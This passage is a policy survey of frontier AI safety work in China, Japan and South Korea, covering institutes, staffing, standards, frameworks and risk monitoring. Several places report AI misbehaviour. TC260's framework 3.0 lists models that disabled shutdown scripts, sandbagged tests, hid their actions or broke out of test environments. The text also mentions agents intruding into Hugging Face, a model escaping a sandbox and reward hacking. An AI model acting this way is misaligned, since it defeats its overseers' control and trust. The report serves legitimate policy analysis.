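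Other legal scholars are drafting whole laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, outlined ten changes for the next version of its model AI law. One covers duties to address the extreme safety risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and another extends those duties to agents. The other eight cover subjects such as the ownership of AI-generated content and the use of AI in public institutions. Two in ten is a fair amount of attention to these risks for a general law, but the state has not adopted the draft.

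The state-backed laboratories do more technical work, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has taken frontier risk furthest. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* calls it "one of the more safety-pilled organizations in China", meaning that its people take the risks seriously. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks, written with Concordia AI, together with tests of recent models, as AI Frontiers reported. The tests covered seven areas:

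- attacking computer systems
- biological and chemical dangers
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception and scheming
- AI research that the model carries out without control
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

In each area, the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that no model should cross. A model below both lines is in the green zone and can go into routine use under monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should stop developing or deploying it. All the recent models the laboratory tested were in the green or yellow zones.

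This is the same kind of test that Western institutes run, and all seven areas concern frontier risk. How reassuring the result is depends on where the laboratory set the thresholds, and the laboratory has a stake in the result because it develops AI models itself. It can publish a red result, but nobody is obliged to act on it, and the laboratory can't make another company withdraw a model.

BAAI, in Beijing, is a government-backed research centre that also develops models and tests them for safety. It has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The United States has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues thought this could deter Americans from working with CnAISDA's members.

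### The city institute and the standards committee

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance acts as an AI safety institute for Beijing, a city with the status of a province. Unlike CnAISDA, it works directly on models. It appears to test Chinese models, and in early 2026 its researchers published a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent then spreading rapidly in China. But McAleese counts only five full-time equivalents at the institute, which is very few for a city with so many AI developers.

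TC260, the main Chinese committee for AI safety standards, has far more influence over companies. It set up a dedicated AI Safety Working Group in March 2026. Before that, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies did most of the work. The new group's chair comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for evaluating IT security. Anyone who persuades this group can therefore reach much of the government's technical staff at once.

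At the first meeting, the chair called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. AI Safety in China lists six published priorities, which are closer to everyday problems: classifying AI applications by risk, assessing how mature a company's security is, chatbots that imitate people, agents, guardrails, and data security. None of the six specifically addresses AI helping with weapons or loss of control over AI, although the work on agents and guardrails could cover part of both. TC260 has since published a 90-page report on agent risks, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

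At CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026, a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "safety capability maturity model", which appears to be a method for the second task on the list. If TC260 adopts it as a standard, companies across China could end up using a method that a handful of people devised. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Concordia AI's chief executive called it the first of its kind in the world.

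### Safety teams at AI companies

Developers can test a model before anyone else can, but they reveal little about who does this work. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments that the AIIA drew up, and 13 signed a separate set on agents in February 2026. Companies have often done little to keep such commitments. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax also joined the international commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, which require developers to state what level of risk would make them take action. By October 2025 none of the three had kept its commitments, according to AI Frontiers, which also found uneven compliance in other countries.

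Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- overall and DeepSeek an F. Western companies ranged from a C+ for Anthropic, the highest grade, to an F for Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral.

In the separate grades for dealing with current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, better than Meta's D-. For risk assessment, all three Chinese firms got an F, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. This is roughly what one would expect, since the Chinese government checks for forbidden or harmful content but has asked for little testing of dangerous capabilities.

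Secrecy may explain part of the gap. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold the details of their internal safety tests. Colville read their technical papers for signs of trouble. Some describe agents that exploited network access they already had or crashed internal systems, which shows that somebody at these companies was watching for such behaviour. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

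In September and October 2026, AI Safety in China covered two other signs of safety work: Z.ai's staged release of its GLM-5.3 model and DeepSeek's efforts to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the intended task. Both are relevant to frontier risk, but they don't show how many people do the work or whether those people could stop a release.

### Concordia AI and its risk monitor

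Concordia AI has offices in Beijing and Singapore and says it takes no government funding. Nearly everything it produces is about AI safety, and much of that is about frontier risk. Besides the newsletter, it has published a survey of AI safety in China every year since 2023, and it holds safety forums and track-two meetings. In spring 2026 it announced seven new team members, which would nearly double McAleese's count of eight full-time equivalents.

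Concordia AI is financially independent but has ties to the Chinese system. Its founder advises the World AI Conference and is an expert member of the AIIA, according to the event page *AI Governance in Singapore*. The organisation also writes papers with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and hosts events with Tsinghua. Much of what English-speaking readers know about these institutions therefore comes from one of their partners. That is a reason to look for a second source where one exists, though it doesn't make Concordia AI's newsletter wrong, and the newsletter's report on CAICT's benchmark was quite critical.

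Concordia AI's most ambitious product is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks how dangerous the leading models are over time. One-off tests by outsiders can't do this, because each uses different questions and soon goes out of date. The first report covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI gives each model a Risk Index for each area.

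OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable in the world, but *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that both families had consistently low risk in all four areas. A very capable model with strong safeguards can evidently score lower on the risk index than a weaker model that complies with dangerous requests. The indices for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, by contrast, spiked early and then fell in at least some areas.

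The report's headline figures use a running maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far. Over the year before the first report, in late 2025, this rose by:

- 31% for cyberattacks
- 38% for biological risks
- 17% for chemical risks
- 50% for loss of control

If the riskiest model so far scored 40 on loss of control and a new one scores 60, the running maximum rises by 50%, even if every other new model is safer than the last generation. The running maximum can never fall. It is useful for tracking the most dangerous model available, which may be all an attacker needs, but it doesn't show how risky a typical model is. A 50% higher index also doesn't mean that harm is 50% more likely.

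The report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July 2026. In August, AI Safety in China announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

A severalfold rise is far larger than anything in the first report. Models became much more capable in that time, especially at cyberattacks, but a new version of a platform can also bring new tests or a new scale. The two sets of indices are comparable only if Concordia AI rescored the older models with the new method, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

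### Thousands of members

80,000 Hours recommends eight Chinese institutions that it says have thousands of members, which means at least 2,000. Very few of those members can be working on severe risks. The illustrative total for all of China, which allows for missing research groups, is 145 full-time equivalents. Even if they all worked at those eight institutions, which they don't, they would be only about 7% of 2,000 members. McAleese's own total of 45 would be about 2%.

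The institutions also work on subjects other than frontier AI risk. CCID helps to run a semiconductor association, Tsinghua's governance institute works on self-driving vehicles, and CAICT tests smartphones. A professor may spend a few weeks a year on frontier risk and count as a member of several bodies. The membership figure reflects the size of the institutions, and using it as a headcount of people working on frontier AI risk would overstate the field at least tenfold.

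China's large institutions can move people onto a problem quickly. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, the industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February 2026. By April, the national cybersecurity team had written separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, TC260 had drafted a guide to using the agent safely, and the AIIA was running security tests with cloud providers.

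But OpenClaw posed a mostly familiar problem. The warnings were about leaked data, malicious plug-ins and known vulnerabilities, and these bodies already had specialists in those areas. Testing whether a model could help a beginner make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and a method that other experts trust. Senior officials could reassign staff to such work within weeks, but training them would take much longer.

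### What independence and state backing allow

Western non-profits can publicly criticise companies by name. The Future of Life Institute published a grade for every firm it reviewed, and its reviewers criticised the military work of Anthropic, the company they had graded highest. CAICT anonymises most of its results, and it is hard to imagine an institute under a Chinese ministry publishing a critical review of a Chinese developer's ties to the army. Independent groups can also campaign against their own government's policy or raise money to address a danger that officials consider remote, while CAICT has to work within its ministry's priorities.

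State-affiliated institutes have much better access to companies and officials. CAICT can invite companies to submit their models for testing and offer a certificate that customers recognise. It can get competitors to sign the same commitments through the AIIA, and its seat on TC260's working group gives it a direct way to turn a test into a national standard. The Future of Life Institute has less leverage because DeepSeek doesn't need its approval, even if it gives the company an F.

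State backing can also restrict public information. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will go through state databases. Colville takes this as a sign that developers who want to be open still need the government's permission.

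Chinese developers release many of their best models as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders, including foreign institutes, can therefore run some tests without asking the developer. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Concordia AI can likewise publish results for DeepSeek and Qwen models by name. Its founder's seat in the AIIA also gives it industry access that most foreign groups lack, but it cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds.

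## Has government attention in China filled the gap?

Unlike Concordia AI, the Chinese government can make a developer fix a dangerous model. It has regulated AI heavily since 2023, and its leaders now speak of keeping AI under human control. If a state with that much power over its companies is working on severe risks, it may matter little that few specialists work on them full-time. This is the best argument that the work isn't neglected, but it depends on what the government has made companies do.

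### What companies must do

The 2023 measures on generative AI have the most force. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, reported in 2025 that a national standard, which took effect that November, requires developers to guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update every month. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list of risks. Some of the others also appear in international standards. The assessment combines content security with ordinary product safety, but a model can apparently pass without anyone checking whether it would help someone make a weapon.

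The government also told its regulators to regulate lightly. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, July 2026) covers the World AI Conference (WAIC) and related events. In it, analyst Kristy Loke recalls that the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted narrow prohibitions that would not deter good-faith innovation.

Most later measures address the same issues. The first national standards on AI security deal with current harms, according to AI Safety in China. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but AI Safety in China notes that it creates no new binding duties for developers. The State Council announced plans for a general AI law in 2023, but the legislature's later plans were vaguer, and scholars wrote the drafts in circulation. The technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle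 Emerging AI Risks*, reported that the regulator, the CAC, was in no hurry to issue new binding law and was working through TC260, the standards committee, instead. A Chinese diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that research on broader legislation was speeding up.

Agents are the main exception. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on them. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which brings it closer to addressing frontier AI risk than any earlier rule. But the phrase could cover an agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake as well as one that resists being switched off. It isn't clear how strictly anyone will enforce the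 policy, because Reuters calls it guidelines in one version of its report and rules in the version carried by The Standard. The mandatory standard on agents, still in draft, should give developers firmer duties.

### What leaders have said

In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that set the reform agenda for the following years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The call was one line in a passage on public safety, addressed to officials, and it set no requirements for companies. It used the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", so it left open which dangers the system should cover.

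In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top policy body, that AI brought risks China had not faced before. He asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This was again an instruction to officials, broad enough to cover deepfakes, data leaks and loss of control. Some work followed that September, when TC260 published guidelines for classifying and responding to AI security incidents, but AI Safety in China found no explicit treatment of frontier risks in them.

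Increasingly senior leaders have attended WAIC. In 2024 Li Qiang became the first premier to attend. He returned in 2025 and said that humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China. Xi gave the opening speech in July 2026, his first in the conference's nine years. He asked the authorities to pay close attention to risks within AI systems and from their use, and said AI should "always remain under human control". A leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

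The speech placed no duty on any developer, but it makes the subject safer for Chinese officials to work on, because their careers depend on following the leadership's priorities. It is also a change from November 2025, when AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the World Internet Conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and omitted AI safety. At that conference, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts had proposed international emergency procedures that included suspending dangerous experiments and stopping the use of a model.

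The day before WAIC opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body that China had proposed a year earlier. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan are reportedly among the founders, and no major Western democracy is. So far WAICO mainly aims to give developing countries access to AI and the skills to use it. Xi promised people from those countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. None of this addresses frontier AI risk, although TC260 wants WAICO to help align countries' rules and technical standards, which could one day include safety tests.

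### From version 2.0 to version 3.0

TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks give the fullest official account of severe risks. The committee has published one every September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and none is binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare version 2.0 to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster.

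In version 1.0, TC260 said it could not rule out loss of control, in which a future AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. In version 2.0, it added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, made preventing loss of control a governing principle, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary for the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in governance thinking.

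Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on the state news agency's website, lists research bodies and companies among its drafters. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), loss of control is no longer only a forecast. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself, and asks for vigilance over whether its speed and direction will escape human control. A separate box sets out behaviour that people in the industry have reported:

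- models that rewrote or disabled the script meant to shut them down
- models that recognised a test and deliberately did worse on it, or hid what they had done
- models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores

The last item fits the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, though TC260 names no company. The committee classes such behaviour as a defect of current models, along with false answers and weak safeguards. It separately lists AI escaping human control in general as a risk to society, and proposes work on internationally agreed norms for catastrophic risks.

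Version 3.0 also has an appendix on managing agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, an article in the South Korean online newspaper OhmyNews, compares its measures to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves high-risk actions, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service. A company could apply these measures now, and they would limit the damage from a misbehaving agent whether the cause was a bug, an attacker or the model's own aims.

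Version 2.0 was already specific about weapons. TC260 warned that extremists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from an AI system that looks up documents. One of its remedies was to leave sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. That would help stop a model from memorising the material, but not from finding it online, which is the route TC260 had described. Sheehan and Singer thought the passage was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that training gives modern models knowledge with military uses.

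Version 3.0 adds a detailed account of cyberweapons. TC260 describes attackers who give orders in ordinary language and may build autonomous weapons that spread. It also describes agents that begin an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. A few days before the release, AI Safety in China reported that the CAC had flagged risks from combining AI with the life sciences.

The frameworks also cover many other dangers. Version 3.0 includes threats to the state's ideology, the narrowing of what people read online, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. TC260 partly states its priorities, giving development and safety equal weight in one clause and calling promoting innovation the first task in the next. The standards the committee has completed also indicate its priorities. By October 2025, it had planned standards to implement version 1.0, and the ones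 that Sheehan and Singer report as complete were about labelling AI-generated content.

The next important standard concerns how to grade risks. TC260 invited organisations to help draft it ten days after releasing version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". The top level would require developers to act on frontier AI risk only if a regulator attached a specific test to it.

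### Talks with the United States

Official talks between China and the United States address frontier AI risk more directly than most domestic rules do. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the first round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese side. The two governments agreed on a new dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. Fudan University (2026) saw the summit as bringing AI into more pragmatic strategic discussions.

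Trump and Xi met again in September. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that Washington then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In mid-October, the newsletter AI Safety in China was still discussing what would come next. Neither government has promised to test, delay or withhold a model.

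Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue* argues that both countries need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, because otherwise the leaders' support creates "a channel rather than a process". An incident channel, for example, needs someone at each end who can tell a serious incident from a minor one. The talks have therefore increased the demand for specialists in both countries but have not supplied any.

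Graylin, a technology executive who attended WAIC, found Chinese officials unlikely to respond to proposals about loss of control, but he thought joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Several Chinese contacts told him they doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

### Where attention has not become effort

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority using a method from its November 2025 report. The method was based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked as a medium priority because they were likely, though not very severe. Loss of control ranked lower, despite its very severe harm, because CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.

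The ranking probably reflects more than one institute's opinion. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the four authors are affiliated with CAICT, its industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. Putting likely problems first makes sense for an inspector planning next year's work, but it works less well for a danger that would leave little time to respond and takes years to prepare for. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation, and it has since added loss of control to its benchmark. The ranking also predates at least one of the incidents in version 3.0's box, the one resembling the Hugging Face attack, so CAICT might now rate loss of control as more likely.

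The same report doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction. AI Safety in China called this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. Three days later, the government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", but its sections on nuclear and biological issues didn't mention AI. Officials evidently don't yet treat the subject consistently.

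CAICT's testing has also been less consistent than its announcements suggest. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, among other things. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, found that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact. The frontier tests announced in 2026 may therefore partly restore testing that CAICT had started and then dropped.

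Officials admit to gaps in testing. Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft version 3.0. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website, he said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, for hidden backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' guardrails. Guardrails stop a chatbot from producing forbidden speech as well as instructions for a weapon, so the lack of testing affects content security too. If the state hasn't yet organised this testing for content security, its highest priority, it is unlikely to have done so for rarer dangers.

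Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China weighed the opportunities of development more heavily than the risks, in both rhetoric and practice. They also took the technical detail in version 2.0 as a sign that Beijing might be starting to act on its talk of safety, which had been mostly symbolic. Events in the year since support both parts of this judgement. Innovation is still described as the "first task", but China has also issued a policy on agents and a far more concrete framework.

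Developers respond mainly to what the state requires. Graylin found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and already find the rules burdensome. Some of their staff argued that American chip export limits make things worse by leaving less computing power for tests. These staff have an obvious interest in saying so, and a company short of chips could still choose to use more of them for safety. If compliance drives these companies, the 2,000 test questions explain much of where their effort goes.

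### Safety for whom?

In an article for the China Media Project, Colville doubted that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. He objected to a growing belief among Western researchers, including Sheehan and Singer, that the two sides were converging. Part of their evidence was the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed. Colville found that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and concluded that "safety" in the commitments probably meant political security first.

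He also looked at sample questions that one of the standard's drafting bodies helped write. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art counts as a form of extremism. He then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models gave stock answers about the government's good work, while Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes but added official ones and praise for national unity. These are only three answers, but they are consistent with the sample questions. On this view, more government work on AI safety could make AI more dangerous to people in China by making it a better tool for controlling them.

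The same institutions also test for severe misuse. In CAICT's tests of coding models, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced methods to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These tests measure how much a model would help a cyberattacker, and they would make sense under any government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for biological misuse and deception also have little to do with censorship.

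Graylin and Triolo came back from the same conference with different impressions, partly because they were looking at different people. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information. He found little attention to weapons misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from company priorities, though some safety institutions were taking it up. Triolo saw a maturing network of laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes that foreign governments should take seriously. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could demand a company's model before release, or that its results affected a regulator's approval. The specialists can test for severe dangers, but the officials with power over a release mostly check for security and control of information.

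For AI governance in general, the Chinese state has more than filled the gap. It has a regulator, binding rules and a filing system, and it regularly issues standards. On frontier AI risk, it has given political permission for work, described the problem well and begun to make rules for agents. It has not yet published a requirement that developers test whether their models could help with biological weapons, or a level of danger at which developers must stop. Most of the people who could write and carry out such rules still belong to the small group in Beijing and Shanghai.

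### The same gap in the West

Western governments also talk about severe AI risks more than they act on them. Chinese experts quoted in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* ask why the United States presents itself as leading the discussion of AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework for regulating AI. America's national risk framework is voluntary, like TC260's, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models largely by agreement with their developers.

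Some Western legal duties specifically concern severe risks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a California law makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's, and CnAISDA has a far smaller staff than Britain's institute. The West has therefore turned somewhat more of its concern about frontier AI risk into jobs and legal duties. But China has stronger general powers over its developers, and could require an industry-wide test faster than Washington could, once its officials decided what to test for.

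## What exists in the rest of Asia?

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India each have a government-backed AI safety institute (AISI). McAleese's headcount left all four out, so they are the obvious place to look for people it missed. In the rest of the region, the visible activity is mostly laws, voluntary guides and a few non-profits.

### Staff and budgets of the institutes

Japan's government thinks its AI Safety Institute is too small. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) strategy paper *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* compared it in April 2026 with the British and American institutes, the two oldest. Japan's had 31 staff, some of whom also held posts at other agencies. Britain's had more than 200 in September 2025, including 90 specialists, and wanted 300. The American one had about 30 in 2024 and wanted 80.

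The budgets differ even more. Britain's institute gets about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The American institute gets $10 million, about an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Cabinet Office lists only 380 million yen (about $2.5 million) for Japan's institute, from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget.

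In September 2026, the South Korean lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon drew attention to the institute's staffing. Only six people there do technical evaluation, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026). The headline of an article in the business daily 이데일리, *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), compares those six with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States.

That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because 200 is close to Britain's whole staff. Britain's 90 specialists outnumber the Korean institute's six evaluators by 15 to one, not 33 to one. The institute also has other researchers, about 30 of whom attended a workshop in January 2026. But six evaluators would still struggle to test every major new model for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

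| Country | Founded | Host | Staff | Budget | Tests for frontier AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Over 200, including 90 specialists (2025) | About £66 million a year | Yes, often before release |
| United States | February 2024 | Department of Commerce | 34 (2026) | $10 million a year | Yes, but it has stopped publishing results |
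| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government IT agency | 31, some with other posts (April 2026) | 380 million yen in one extra budget, 8.8 billion yen in the next | Not by itself as of April 2026; mainly guides and standards |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | Six evaluators; about 30 researchers at one workshop (2026) | Smaller than the three above | Some work on weapons risks; few evaluators |
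| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Part of the centre's staff | S$50 million for the whole centre (2022) | Some; mainly research and testing methods |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Spread across partner institutions | 204.6 million rupees for all the mission's safety work (2024) | Mainly bias, deepfakes and privacy |

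The American institute is currently a poor model. According to the Associated Press, its director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. It has also changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Asian institute with 34 staff would match it in staff numbers, but that wouldn't show whether anyone can use the institute's results.

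### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024, two months after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for it. The institute's overview lists 12 ministries and agencies and five public research bodies that take part (J-AISI, 2026). Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo.

The Cabinet Office found that in its first two years the institute could neither build its own evaluation tools nor test models itself. Japan's national laboratories knew a good deal about AI safety, but the institute had not managed to direct their work and mostly used their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built datasets to make Japanese-language models safer, and the institute gave them to other countries under its own name. The institute also paid NEC, an electronics company, and others to build a tool that automatically checks models for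 harmful output.

Nobody at Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) was checking models for hidden backdoors or deliberate misbehaviour. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money, which it said had limited the institute to producing guides for companies. The industry ministry (経済産業省) had reached a similar judgement in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

The guides cover topics such as red-teaming, data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. The institute also runs working groups on healthcare and robotics, where companies test safety methods on their own products. This work is AI governance in the broad sense. It may be very useful to a hospital buying an AI system, but very little of it would help anyone test whether a new model could assist in making a pathogen.

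Politicians had decided to expand the institute before these two judgements. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported the first step in December 2025. That month the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked for 60 staff, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a target of 200, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap is slower, with 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

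The institute's funding has grown faster than its staff, so a shortage of money no longer explains why Japan has so few testers. The extra budget for fiscal 2025 set aside 8.8 billion yen (about $59 million) to strengthen the institute, 23 times the earlier sum. Spread over 60 staff, that would be nearly $1 million each, though much of it will go on computing, testing equipment and outside contracts, including research on robots that work alongside people. The money is also a one-off, and the Cabinet Office was still looking for a way to give the institute stable funding.

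Hiring is harder. The party proposed letting the institute pay more than civil-service salaries, and the government asked ministries to lend the institute about 13 officials. Three would work on AI security and defence, and five on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification. The officials would stay only one or two years, so many would leave soon after learning the subject.

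The institute's stated purpose also gives it a reason to promote AI adoption. *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), a presentation from May 2026, describes the aim as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Preventing threats to national security is one of three roles under that aim, alongside spreading trustworthy products and helping Japanese industry through international standards.

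Japan's clearest work on severe risks is still a plan. Its AI Safety Institute intends to build a testing environment and then check new models for dangerous misuse. The institute's roadmap lists chemical and biological weapons on the same line as deepfakes and copyright infringement, so it is unclear how much effort the weapons tests will get. Under a memorandum signed in October 2025, the institute shares evaluation methods and develops tests with Anthropic. It also leads work on joint testing in the international network of AI safety institutes.

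Japan's main law on AI is the AI Act of May 2025. It requires the government to write a basic plan and guidelines, and to investigate cases where AI harms people's rights (Foreign Press Center Japan [FPCJ], 2025). Companies have a duty to cooperate with government measures. The Cabinet Office classes this approach as "soft law". In June 2026, six months after adopting the basic plan, the government released a draft revision. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the government revised the plan with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, and that the draft highlights the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

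Sources conflict on whether Japan has signed the most recent international statement on frontier AI risk. The declaration in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Dutch government lists Japan among the nine countries that signed it on 9 November 2026. But in El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report, Japan's chief cabinet secretary says his government decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. South Korea, Singapore and India are not on the Dutch list.

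### South Korea

South Korea's AI safety institute, in the technology district of Pangyo south of Seoul, opened on 27 November 2024 and already does some work on frontier AI risk. In January 2026 it hosted a four-day exchange with American officials and scientists on how AI could affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the institute's own account (인공지능안전연구소, 2026), the 11 American participants came from the State Department, two national laboratories and the American AI safety centre. They concentrated on biology, and the institute presented a method for mapping emerging AI risks to national security.

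The institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, told Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, that institutes around the world were making a similar shift, from theoretical threats to security problems such as malicious use. He also expected funding to rise sharply in 2026 and wanted to spend the increase on more testing. Lee's count of six evaluators was made nine months into that year, so the extra money had not yet produced a large testing team.

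Just before the institute's second anniversary, its director, Kim, stressed in an interview the importance of a safety system whose benefits ordinary people could feel (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He said the public needed somewhere to take new worries about AI. With so few evaluators, the institute will find it hard to meet that need and also test models for weapons risks.

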